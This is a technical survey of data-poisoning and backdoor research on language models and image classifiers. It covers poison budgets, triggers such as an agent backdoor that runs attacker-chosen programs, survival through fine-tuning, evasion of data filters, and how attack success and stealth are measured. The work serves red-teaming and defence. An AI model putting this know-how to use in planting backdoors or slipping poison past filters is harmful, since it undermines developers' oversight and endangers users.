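Souly and colleagues used cheaper stand-ins to test different ways of spreading the poison through training. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through. This time the trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German. At each training step, Pythia processes a batch of 1,024 passages and then adjusts its parameters. The researchers poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of the passages in a batch, and inserted a poisoned batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step.

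The backdoor's success depended mainly on how many poisoned passages the model had seen, and clean batches in between made little difference. However, the model needed more poisoned passages when they were packed into a few batches. The researchers suspect that it needs a certain number of updates on poisoned data, however much poison each batch contains. A real attacker's documents would probably be scattered thinly, so a red team that saves time by packing its poison into a few batches may overestimate how much an attacker needs.

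To test a harmful backdoor, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. According to a formula the researchers fitted to these results, the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate rises slightly, from about 30 in a set of 1,000 to about 34 in a set of 100,000. They warn that a different range of data could produce a different formula.

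They also planted the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the backdoor work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Raising the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model, to 16 times its lowest value cut the number needed from 90 to 20. A count from one test therefore doesn't apply to a developer who trains with different settings.

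*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives a similar result as a percentage. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples in a fine-tuning set made the attack succeed more than 90% of the time. That 2% was 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples, or less than 0.4% of all 24,500 examples in the set. A reader who didn't know what each percentage was a share of might think 2% and 0.4% described different attacks.

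### Larger models and other behaviours

Souly and colleagues say they explored only a narrow range of backdoors, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poison. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that even if 250 documents can teach a model to produce gibberish, the same number would not necessarily teach it to leak data. It also points out that 13 billion parameters is far below the size of frontier models. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication on a larger pretrained model.

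Hu and colleagues tested a more harmful behaviour on smaller models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They pretrained the models and turned them into agents that carry out requests by running commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. The trigger was either a string of rare characters or any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request. The most effective poison consisted of ordinary-looking technical documents that presented the link between trigger and command as fact.

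With the file-path trigger and 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, the largest agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. The two smaller agents did so on 51.9% and 13.1%. All three were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger models were more vulnerable to the same quantity of poison.

With 250 documents, the attack failed completely in all five runs. These documents were only about 200 tokens each, so together they held about an eighth as much text as the 250 in Souly and colleagues' gibberish study. With 2,500 documents, the poisoned text came to about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than in that study, but the attack still produced the command on at most 1.4% of prompts. The 250-document threshold therefore does not apply to every backdoor.

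It is harder to tell from this study whether a larger fixed number of poisoned documents would work at every model size. With 50,000 documents and the rare-character trigger, the success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest, each trained on an amount of text suited to its size. Each figure comes from a single run, which isn't enough to answer the question because results can vary widely between runs. At the 0.1% share, where the researchers ran each experiment three times, success rates for the largest model with this trigger ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

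For a subtler kind of behaviour, the percentage of poisoned data does seem to matter. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told one model to love a certain person, country or religion while it wrote short answers to everyday questions. They removed every answer that hinted at the subject and fine-tuned other models on the rest. Those models still picked up the preference. When the subject was Catholicism, 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. If only the number of poisoned examples mattered, the second set should have had a stronger effect.

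Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, also work with shares, but they study a general loss of quality. In their pretraining runs, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text was roughly

*Δ* = *C* *ε*ᵃ,

where *ε* is the poisoned share of the training data. Both *C* and *a* changed with the size of the model and the length of training, so a curve fitted to one small model would give the wrong answer for a larger one.

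The difference may arise because clean data does not contradict a backdoor. If the trigger never occurs in ordinary text, adding more of that text gives the model no new evidence about what should follow the trigger. Clean examples do contradict a general preference, so adding more of them would weaken it, much as clean examples held the boundary in place in the invented classifier that averaged its examples. None of these studies tests this explanation directly.

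### Later training

To turn a pretrained model into a chatbot, developers usually fine-tune it on example answers, then train it to prefer better answers over worse ones. They often add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. A backdoor planted during pretraining affects the chatbot's users only if it survives this later training.

Souly and colleagues did not put their gibberish models through these stages, but they did run a simulation with the language-switching backdoor, training poisoned models to answer German questions in English. In Pythia, 2,000 such examples brought the attack's success rate close to zero, and in GPT-3.5-turbo, about 100 cut it to below 30%. This training directly targeted the planted behaviour. Ordinary safety training similarly works against a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, but developers would have no reason to train against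 a behaviour they hadn't thought of.

Zhang and colleagues used a more realistic sequence of fine-tuning and preference training. Three of their four attacks persisted at a poisoned share of 0.1%. These made the model produce gibberish, repeat a private prompt, or favour a chosen product or false claim. The gibberish attack persisted even at 0.001%, or 1 million tokens. The fourth attack, which was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not measurably persist. Its trigger still changed the model's answers, often making them incoherent. The researchers suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the behaviour, so this failure is little evidence that large models would resist the attack.

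Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor worked about equally well in their largest model after each stage of post-training. It succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. After pretraining alone, the average was only 30.2%, because the model hadn't yet learned the conversation format, so a team that stopped testing at that point would have badly underestimated the risk.

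*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend with model size. The researchers poisoned models with claims that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When poison made up 0.1% of the training text, a model with 65 million parameters favoured the chosen company 18.6 percentage points more often, and 7.4 points of this remained after clean fine-tuning. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the same fine-tuning reduced the effect from 19.0 points to 2.6. The researchers increased the training text in step with model size, so the larger model was trained on 20 times as many poisoned tokens, yet it kept less of the bias.

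So a tester who extrapolated from Hu and colleagues' results would predict that frontier models are more vulnerable than small ones, while a tester who used Graf and colleagues' results would predict the opposite. The studies differ in the planted behaviour, the fine-tuning data and the range of model sizes, any of which could explain the disagreement.

*Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes an attack that poisoned the reasoning examples used to fine-tune a model with 3 billion parameters. Later preference training on 10,000 mathematical solutions weakened the attack but left its success rate above 50%, and also lowered the model's benchmark scores.

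### Filtering

Most of these experiments did not test whether the poison would get into the training data, and a developer's filters could easily catch documents full of random characters. Graf and colleagues estimated how much poison would get through if an attacker posted it in website comment sections. They inserted test comments into saved copies of web pages and ran the pages through the filters of an open training pipeline. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page will succeed.

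At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training set would have to try about 190,000, which the researchers consider feasible with automated posting. But this estimate combines two studies that used different kinds of text. The test comments were fluent questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, while Souly and colleagues' documents were much longer and mostly gibberish. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments would plant a backdoor, or that gibberish would pass these filters at the same rate. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed the gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the biased claims.

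Fine-tuning sets are smaller and easier to inspect, but filters have trouble there too. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones. Most of the filters found none of the poison. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, where a filter that flags every poisoned example and no clean ones scores 1. In Draganov and colleagues' study, a language model told exactly how the attack worked still caught less than 6% of the poisoned examples. Having another model paraphrase every answer usually weakened the attack without stopping it.

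Gibberish is therefore a convenient behaviour for measuring how much poison an attack needs, but a poor one for judging whether real poison would reach the model. A red team that wants to know both needs a second test with more natural text.

### What a stand-in test can support

A successful test on a stand-in shows that a certain amount of poison was enough to produce a certain behaviour within the range of model sizes and training conditions tested. Such a result can refute a general claim. Souly and colleagues' result, for example, refutes the idea that an attacker always needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training data. It does not show how likely 250 documents would be to compromise a particular commercial model.

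A failed test is weaker evidence than a successful one. Better poison might have worked, as with any approximate attack, or the stand-in may have been too weak to learn the behaviour. Hu and colleagues also tried poison written as sample conversations, as earlier studies had done. With the same 0.1% budget and the file-path trigger, the conversations succeeded on 3.2% of prompts in the largest model, compared with 92.7% for the documents that stated the link as a fact.

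For others to judge the extrapolation, the report has to give the number of parameters, the amount of clean text, and the amount of poison in documents, in tokens and as a share of the training data. It should say at which stage the poison entered and whether the team trained from scratch or from a checkpoint. It should also list any filters the poison had to pass and every later stage of training, with the success rate after each stage. The team should test several model sizes, since one small model can't show a trend, and should repeat the runs because results can vary widely. In Hu and colleagues' three runs of the file-path attack on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, final success rates ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

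Only developers can check the extrapolation at full size. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, using several different amounts of poisoned data, and check which remain at the end. Developers are paying for these runs anyway, so the test would add little cost.

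## Scoring an attack

The recycling firm's red team reported a 95% success rate after testing one poisoned model on 9,000 stickered photographs. To rely on that figure, a reader needs to know how the team counted successes and how much the rate might change if the team trained the model again.

For a backdoor, the attack success rate (ASR) is

ASR = (1/*n*) Σ *F*(*yᵢ*, *M*(*T*(*xᵢ*))),

where *xᵢ* is one of *n* test inputs and *yᵢ* its correct answer, *T* adds the trigger, and *M* is the poisoned model. *F* is the rule for success, which gives 1 if the attacker got what he wanted and 0 if he did not. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, define the rate this way after reviewing 65 papers. They also let *F* take values in between, for instance to grade how insulting an answer is. In a targeted attack without a trigger,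 *T* leaves the input unchanged.

Clean accuracy is the share of *m* ordinary test inputs that the poisoned model gets right:

clean accuracy = (1/*m*) Σ 1[*M*(*xⱼ*) = *yⱼ*],

where the last term counts 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that writes text needs some other measure of quality, such as perplexity.

The choice of *F* changes the result. *Sleeper Agent* (2021) tested a backdoor on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The poisoned models put 82.05% of images carrying the trigger in the attacker's chosen class and classified 14.86% correctly. If any mistake counts as success, the attack's success rate rises from 82.05% to 85.14%.

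Neither measure means much alone. A model that classified everything as cardboard would have a success rate of 100%, but its clean accuracy would be too low for the firm to use it. A model that had learned nothing from the poison would have excellent clean accuracy, but the attack would have failed. The firm's team also scored a clean control model, which matters because some attacks seem to succeed without any poison. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studied backdoors in adapters, small sets of extra parameters that adjust a language model. An adapter trained on no poisoned examples still had a success rate of 1.7%.

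The control also shows whether the poison did any general damage. In *Sleeper Agent*, accuracy on unaltered images averaged 92.16% for clean models and 92.00% for poisoned ones. In the class whose images the attacker wanted misclassified, it went from 92.55% to 91.77%, a drop smaller than its margin of error. Teams should report that class separately, because when there are ten classes of equal size, a drop in one class's accuracy lowers the average by only a tenth as much.

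### Sampling error

A success rate from a limited number of trials is an estimate. If the trials are independent, its standard error is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the observed rate. With 92 successes in 100 trials, this gives 92% plus or minus 2.7 percentage points. The same rate from 12 trials would have a standard error of about 7.8 points. Researchers often multiply the standard error by 1.96 to get an interval that should contain the true rate 95% of the time.

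Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this method makes small tests look more precise than they are. In their simulations, intervals calculated from 100 trials contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. With fewer trials, the method can produce impossible answers. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a 1927 formula that statistical software includes. The table compares the simple method with Wilson's for three invented results.

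| Successes | Standard error | Simple 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 of 100 | 2.7 points | 87% to 97% | 85% to 96% |
| 11 of 12 | 8.0 points | 76% to 107% | 65% to 99% |
| 12 of 12 | 0 points | 100% to 100% | 76% to 100% |

A perfect score from 12 trials is therefore compatible with an attack that fails almost a quarter of the time.

Poisoning studies often run few trials because each trial may need its own training run. In a targeted attack on one image, a whole run gives only one result, success or failure. Some of these experiments took up to 1 hour 40 minutes each on CIFAR-10, a small dataset. At that speed, 12 trials take 20 hours on one graphics processor, and 100 take about a week.

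In a backdoor test, a team can try the trigger on thousands of inputs with one model, which gives a precise success rate for that model. For the recycling firm's 9,000 photographs, the formula gives a standard error of only 0.23 points. But this doesn't account for differences between training runs, and another run could produce a model with a very different rate. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) trained models on CIFAR-10 with four kinds of backdoor, using five random seeds for each. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run. For three of the backdoors, success rates varied by less than half a point. For WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warp of the image, they ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%.

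Statisticians call results clustered when they share a source, such as a training run. The standard error has a version for clustered results, but Bowyer and colleagues found that it too gives misleading intervals when data are scarce. With only one training run, this standard error is exactly zero because there is no second run to compare.

A simple remedy is to treat each training run as one observation. *Sleeper Agent* did this over 24 runs, each with a new trigger and a new pair of classes, and reported a standard error of 5.80 points. Multiplying by √24 gives a standard deviation of about 28 points between the success rates of individual runs. Pooling 1,000 images from each run and treating them as 24,000 independent trials would have given a standard error of about 0.25 points.

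Single runs can also mislead a team about how much poison an attack needs. In the adapter study, the researchers first trained only once with each amount of poison, and the success rate was 1.7% with 10 poisoned examples and 100% with 25. They point out that this apparent sharp threshold could instead be a gradual rise with large differences between seeds, so they repeated the test with more seeds and smaller steps.

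### When two rates are comparable

Two success rates can have narrow error bars and still not be comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain why with an example from medicine. If one group of researchers reports two-year survival on a new drug and another reports three-year survival on the old one, comparing the results reveals little about which drug is better, however many patients took part.

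One paper treats an attack's success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on what counts as success, the attacker's goal, and the conditions under which the attacker works. Two rates are comparable only if it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities, which the paper calls conceptual coherence, and if each test measures its own probability accurately, which it calls measurement validity.

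The paper's examples come from jailbreaking, where an attacker words a prompt so that a model complies with a request it should refuse. It covers only attacks by prompting, not those that use a model's weights or fine-tuning, so applying it to poisoning takes some extra work.

One of its examples is a study that compared two jailbreaks and reported success rates of 89% for the new one and 31% for the older one. For each harmful request, the new method generated 392 answers and a scoring program picked the most promising, while the older method produced only one answer. If a request has a 1% chance of success per try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The paper therefore tested the effect of repetition alone. Unaltered harmful requests were sent to a Llama 2 chatbot 50 times each, and for 83% of the requests at least one answer counted as harmful. The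 best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same chatbot, although with a different judge.

Poisoning studies count repeated tries too. Hu and colleagues reported 92.7% success with the file-path backdoor, allowing 32 attempts per prompt. If every attempt on every prompt had the same chance of success, about 8% would be enough to produce that figure. Ranking this backdoor against one that scored 90% on single attempts would therefore be misleading. Counting repeated tries is reasonable if the threat model lets the attacker try again, but the report has to give the number of attempts.

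### Mistakes by the judge

With image classifiers, a program can compare the model's answer with the attacker's chosen class and make no mistakes. When the planted behaviour is a biased or harmful answer, somebody has to judge the text, and this judge is often another language model. Let *a* be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Then

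expected rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally vulnerable systems, both with *a* = 0.5, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The judge scores one system at 0.60 and the other at 0.46. These figures imply that on the first system it recognises 90% of successes and counts 30% of failures as successes, so the expected rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60. On the second system it recognises 76% of successes and miscounts 16% of failures, which gives 0.46. Because the judge's accuracy is the same on both systems, measuring it would not reveal the problem.

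If the team knows both error rates, it can work backwards to the true rate:

*a* = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Here both systems score 0.5. To estimate the judge's error rates, people have to check a sample of its decisions for each model separately.

In a poisoning test, the clean control model provides part of this information. If the clean model never shows the planted behaviour, its *a* is 0 and any successes the judge reports are false positives. But the poisoned model may write differently, so the judge may make different mistakes on its answers. For example, a judge that only looked for refusals would have counted many of the incoherent answers in Zhang and colleagues' harmful-request attack as successes.

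### What poisoning adds

In jailbreaking, the model stays the same while the tester varies the prompts. In poisoning, the attack produces the model, so the underlying probability also depends on how that model came about. It can be written as

*a* = Pr[the attack on target *t* succeeds in the model trained on *D* ∪ *Dₚ* with random choices *r*],

where *t*, the poison set *Dₚ* and *r* vary over the range that the threat model allows. For a backdoor, the target is the trigger together with the inputs that carry it.

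The random choices *r* include the model's starting parameters and the order of the data. A real attacker can't choose which training run the victim will deploy, so the average over several runs is usually the relevant figure. If a team trains eight models and counts the attack as successful when any of them misbehaves, an attack that works in 10% of runs will appear to succeed 57% of the time.

The poison set varies because most methods of making it start from random images or random alterations. Geiping and colleagues made eight versions and kept the one with the best gradient match, which was fair because an attacker could do the same before delivering the poison. It would be unfair to train the victim on all eight and report the one that worked best, because the attacker would not have had that information. An attacker could approximate it by training surrogates, but that extra training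 should count toward the attack's budget.

A team with a fixed number of training runs has to choose what to vary between them. *Sleeper Agent* uses a new target, poison set and seed for every run, which gives a good estimate of the overall average but doesn't show what caused the differences between runs. Repeating the same attack with several seeds shows whether a failure was due to bad luck in training or a target that is hard to attack.

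### Easy and hard targets

*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much attack success varies between targets. The researchers used gradient matching to try to get each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images of planes misclassified as each of the nine other classes, with 1% of the training set poisoned. They trained eight models for each of these 900 attacks. The average success rate was 78.94%, but few attacks were near the average: 58.67% worked in all eight models, and 17.44% worked in fewer than 40% of the models.

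The researchers then looked for a way to predict which images would be hard to poison, using only clean models. Their main measure, ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), is based on how consistently a model classifies the image correctly while it is still learning. They train clean models from *M* random starting points and check the prediction after each of *N* passes through the data:

EPA = (1/*MN*) Σₘ Σₙ 1[*fₘ,ₙ*(*x*) = *y*],

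where *fₘ,ₙ* is model *m* after pass *n*. With 100 models and 40 passes, each image's score is the share of 4,000 predictions that were correct. An image that the model gets right early and keeps getting right should be hard to move into another class.

For planes, the attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 images with the highest EPA and 93.83% of the time on the 50 with the lowest. Poison may not explain all of this gap, because clean models also often misclassify low-EPA images. In a later comparison, the researchers removed 1,135 of 9,000 pairs of image and false label because a clean model already gave the image that label.

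A separate experiment avoids most of this problem by using only images that every clean model classified correctly at the end of training. The victim retrained only the last layer of a pretrained network. Feature collision succeeded on 1.2% of the hard targets and 28.4% of the easy ones. A related attack, bullseye polytope, succeeded on 49.8% and 94.7% respectively.

An attack's success rate depends on the target as well as the amount of poison. In a small comparison of ten hard and ten easy target images, poisoning 5% of the training set gave a success rate of 72.5% on the hard images, while poisoning only 0.1% gave 70.0% on the easy ones.

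EPA identifies extremes better than it predicts individual results. Among 200 randomly chosen images of planes, its correlation with the success rate was only −0.144 for gradient matching and −0.511 for bullseye polytope, where −1 would be perfect prediction. It failed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. In one comparison, gradient matching succeeded on 65.6% of the images with the highest EPA and 25.0% of those with the lowest, the reverse of what EPA predicts. The researchers suspect that the models had too few examples of each class to learn steadily.

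The finished model's confidence is no substitute for EPA. In one test, a group of images with an average confidence of 99.85% had a success rate of 46.8%, while a group with 99.99% had a success rate of 90.5%.

EPA also gives the same score whichever false label the attacker wants. A second measure, poisoning distance, takes the label into account:

*δ* = min{*η* > 0 : *f*(*x*; *w* − *ηg*) = *yₚ*}.

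Here *w* stands for the clean model's parameters, *yₚ* is the false label, and *g* is the gradient of the loss for that label. The distance *δ* is the smallest single step along the gradient that makes the model give the false label. Computing it for all nine false labels of an image takes 1.3 seconds and requires no poisoning. For ships, the hardest false label had an average distance of 0.119 and a success rate of 67%, while the easiest had 0.085 and 93%. For horses, the harder label had the shorter distance, so the distance put the labels in the wrong order.

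Xu and colleagues recommend reporting success on the hardest targets, which they call the worst case. That is the worst case for the attacker, whereas the worst case for the system's owner is an attacker who can choose among many targets and picks an easy one. A company that worries about a particular malicious file needs the success rate for that file, or at least for files about as hard to poison. An average over random targets gives neither the rate for easy targets nor the rate for a particular file, so a report should also give the spread. None of these measures applies to backdoors, whose difficulty depends largely on the trigger.

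### Stealth

A successful attack may still be easy to notice. Fendley and colleagues found that researchers use "stealthiness" for several properties, including poison that is hard to detect, a small poison budget, correct labels and normal clean accuracy. They suggest scoring the stealthiness of the poisoned data and the poisoned model separately. They also propose counting the poisoned examples whose labels a human would dispute, instead of classifying the whole attack as clean-label or not.

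Tajalli and colleagues tested whether different measures of stealth agree. They ran ten backdoor attacks on four image datasets, mostly at two poison budgets, which gave 76 combinations. They measured how much each trigger changed the image, how far triggered images were from ordinary ones in the model's feature space, and how much the backdoor depended on a few parts of the network.

Measures of the same kind mostly ranked the attacks in a similar order. Measures of visible change had an average rank correlation of 0.66 with one another, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. But their correlation with the measures of the network's internals was −0.24, with enough uncertainty that the true value could be zero. BppAttack, which slightly reduces the number of colour shades in an image, left the smallest visible trace of the ten attacks but one of the larger traces inside the network.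 No attack had the smallest trace on all three kinds of measure.

A backdoor that fails can look extremely stealthy. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, BppAttack with 5% of the data poisoned had a success rate of 73.6%, and the trigger changed activity in the network by 59.2 on one of the measures. With 0.3% poisoned, the change fell to 0.39, but the success rate fell to 1.02%, so there was almost no backdoor to find. Tajalli and colleagues therefore want stealth reported together with the success rate.

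The result also depends on the stage at which a team measures. Narcissus, a clean-label attack, uses a trigger about three times as strong at the time of use as in the training images, so a filter on the deployed system has a stronger trigger to detect than someone reviewing the training data. All but one of these measures also require the trigger or the poisoned training examples, so they suit a red team that made the poison itself. They don't show whether a defender without that knowledge would find the poison. Testing that requires actual defenders.

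### Cost and a common set of measures

Attackers must make trade-offs both to succeed and to go unnoticed. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a study of attacks that plant false documents where a chatbot will look them up, calls this the "attack tax". It compares attacks on their success, the access and computation they require, and how suspicious their documents look. It argues that almost any attack can seem effective if the tester gives the attacker full knowledge and unlimited documents.

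Computing time also influences which attacks researchers test. On one graphics processor, feature collision took Xu and colleagues 40 seconds per attack and bullseye polytope 100 seconds. An older method, convex polytope, took more than an hour, so they left it out of experiments that needed thousands of attacks. But an attacker with a single target could easily spare an hour, so a team that drops a method because it is slow to test should say so.

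Researchers have made several proposals for a common set of measures. Zhao and colleagues suggest four, which they don't define: poisoning success rate, a stealth score, loss of model robustness, and computational overhead. The disagreements that Tajalli and colleagues found make a single stealth score hard to justify. Tajalli and colleagues instead propose a reporting template that lists the threat model, poison budget, clean accuracy and success rate, followed by separate figures for each kind of trace.

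Fendley and colleagues provide the fullest set of formulas. Besides the success rate and clean performance, they define efficiency as the relation between the success rate and the poisoned share of the data, which a team can plot as a curve. They define persistence as the success rate measured again after a change to the model, such as fine-tuning or a defence. However, the attacker sets the success rule *F*, and the team must supply the functions that score stealth. Two teams could use the same formula with different judges or numbers of tries and publish rates that aren't comparable.

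## Why tests and organisations disagree

Two teams can test the same attack, score it correctly and still report very different success rates. To measure how large these differences can be, Schwarzschild and colleagues rebuilt four published attacks on image classifiers in 2021. They ran each attack under conditions close to those in its original paper, then changed the conditions one at a time.

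Two of the attacks, feature collision and convex polytope, aim at a single target image. Feature collision places each poisoned image on top of the target in feature space, while convex polytope surrounds the target with poisoned images. The other two attacks plant backdoors while keeping the labels correct. The clean-label backdoor attack distorts images to make them hard to classify, then adds a patch that gives the model an easier clue to the label. The hidden-trigger attack is the backdoor version of feature collision.

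### One change at a time

The four attacks succeeded in 92%, 88%, 86% and 69% of 100 trials each in the near-original settings, but these settings had little in common. Feature collision used 50 poisoned images among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, convex polytope used five in a set of 500, and the two backdoor attacks used 500 and 800. Feature collision and the hidden-trigger attack also targeted versions of AlexNet, an older network that few developers would still choose.

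The table gives each attack's success rate in per cent after a single change. An asterisk means the original settings already met the condition, and a dash means the researchers did not test it.

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-original settings | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Data augmentation, Adam optimiser | 42 | 37 | – | – |
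| Data augmentation, SGD optimiser | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, as victim | 4 | 88* | 80 | 18 |
| No colour value changed by more than 8 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Victim pretrained on a different dataset | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
| Network unknown to the attacker | 4 | 16 | 86* | 2 |
| Target image flipped left to right | 7 | 40 | – | – |

With 100 trials, the standard error of these rates is at most 5 points, so most of the drops are too large to be due to chance. Many of the changes are also unrelated to security. For example, developers use data augmentation, which randomly flips and crops the training images, to improve accuracy. It weakened all four attacks, although these tests also rescaled the pixel values.

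SGD and Adam are optimisers, the rules used to adjust a model's parameters during training. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that models trained with SGD are significantly harder to poison than those trained with Adam, but their figures support this for only one of the two attacks they tested with both optimisers. With data augmentation, switching from Adam to SGD cut the convex polytope attack's success rate from 37% to 12%. The feature collision attack's success rate rose from 42% to 51%, a difference that could be due to chance.

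Three of the attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time against a network the attacker did not know, partly because of how the attacker prepared. In a later test with 250 poisoned images in a training set of 2,500, feature collision succeeded against unknown networks 17% of the time when the attacker designed the poison on one network and 69% when the attacker used several. A low success rate against an unknown network may therefore reflect the particular attack method more than the victim's safety.

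Flipping the target image matters for attacks on physical objects. An attacker who wants a camera to miss his car can't rely on the camera taking the exact picture he used to make the poison.

Some of the conditions that change the results look too trivial to report. The clean-label backdoor's success rate fell from 86% to 2% when the researchers kept its patch at 3 by 3 pixels but used the pattern from the other backdoor attack. The hidden-trigger attack succeeded 69% of the time with an 8-by-8 patch and 20% of the time with a 3-by-3 patch.

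The original papers on feature collision and convex polytope mostly used fixed pairs of classes, such as aeroplanes and frogs. This did not inflate the results, because the attacks scored 80% and 83% on those pairs, slightly less than on random pairs.

Finally, the researchers increased the size of the dataset, adding poisoned and clean images together so that the poison stayed at exactly 1%.

| Poisoned images and training set | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
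|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 500 | 46% | 100% | 6% | 26% |
| 50 of 5,000 | 63% | 88% | 10% | 50% |
| 200 of 20,000 | 76% | 76% | 4% | 56% |
| 500 of 50,000 | 78% | 26% | 92% | 53% |

A team that used the smallest set would report that convex polytope beats feature collision by 54 points, while a team that used the largest would report that it loses by 52. The clean-label backdoor hardly works with 200 poisoned images and nearly always works with 500, which suggests it needs a minimum number of them. Convex polytope got weaker even though the attacker had 100 times as many poisoned images, so for this attack the extra clean data mattered more. Two papers that both report "1% poisoned" may therefore describe tests of very different threats.

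### A common benchmark

Schwarzschild and colleagues then proposed a benchmark with the same rules for every attack. It limits changes to colour values to 8, sets backdoor patches at 5 by 5 pixels and takes its targets from a fixed random list. In the transfer tests, the victim retrains the last layer of a network trained on other data. On CIFAR-10, 25 of the 2,500 images used for this are poisoned. When the victim trains from scratch, the attacker gets 500 poisoned images. On TinyImageNet, the attacker gets 250 in both cases.

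The benchmark added two newer attacks, bullseye polytope and gradient matching. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, known network | CIFAR-10, unknown network | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, known network | TinyImageNet, unknown network | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
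| Bullseye polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
| Gradient matching | – | – | 26 | – | – | 32 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

No attack leads in every column, though bullseye polytope leads in four of the six. Some of the leads could easily be due to chance, including the hidden-trigger attack's one-point advantage against unknown networks and the gap between 44% and 32% in the last column, which rests on only 25 trials per attack. The ranking changes most clearly on CIFAR-10, where bullseye polytope leads by a wide margin when the victim retrains one layer but almost never works when the victim trains from scratch.

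The averages also hide differences between networks. Gradient matching's 26% is the average of 45% on ResNet-18, the type of network the attacker used to design the poison, and 25% and 8% on two others.

The paper also gives two versions of some of its results. For the known network on CIFAR-10, feature collision scores 22% in the main text and 16% in the appendix, while convex polytope scores 33% and 24%. Anyone who compares a new attack with these figures should say which version they used.

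### Defences tested on easy problems

Tests of defences have similar problems. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences published from 2018 to 2025, nearly all at nine leading AI and security conferences. More than 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Only about 20% of the papers used the much larger ImageNet-1K.

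About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). These figures contradict the claim in the review's introduction that researchers "almost never" test against such attackers. Only 9 of the 183 papers reported measuring how stealthy the attacks were. Without that measurement, a reader can't tell whether a defence is good at finding backdoors or was only tested on conspicuous ones.

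The researchers then tested a selection of defences themselves, in more than 3,000 experiments with five attacks, four types of network and three datasets. NAD and PDB did best on the smaller datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-100. NAD retrains the poisoned model to imitate a copy of itself that has been fine-tuned on clean data, and PDB intervenes during training. On MNIST, PDB kept clean accuracy at about 99% and the attack success rate below 10%.

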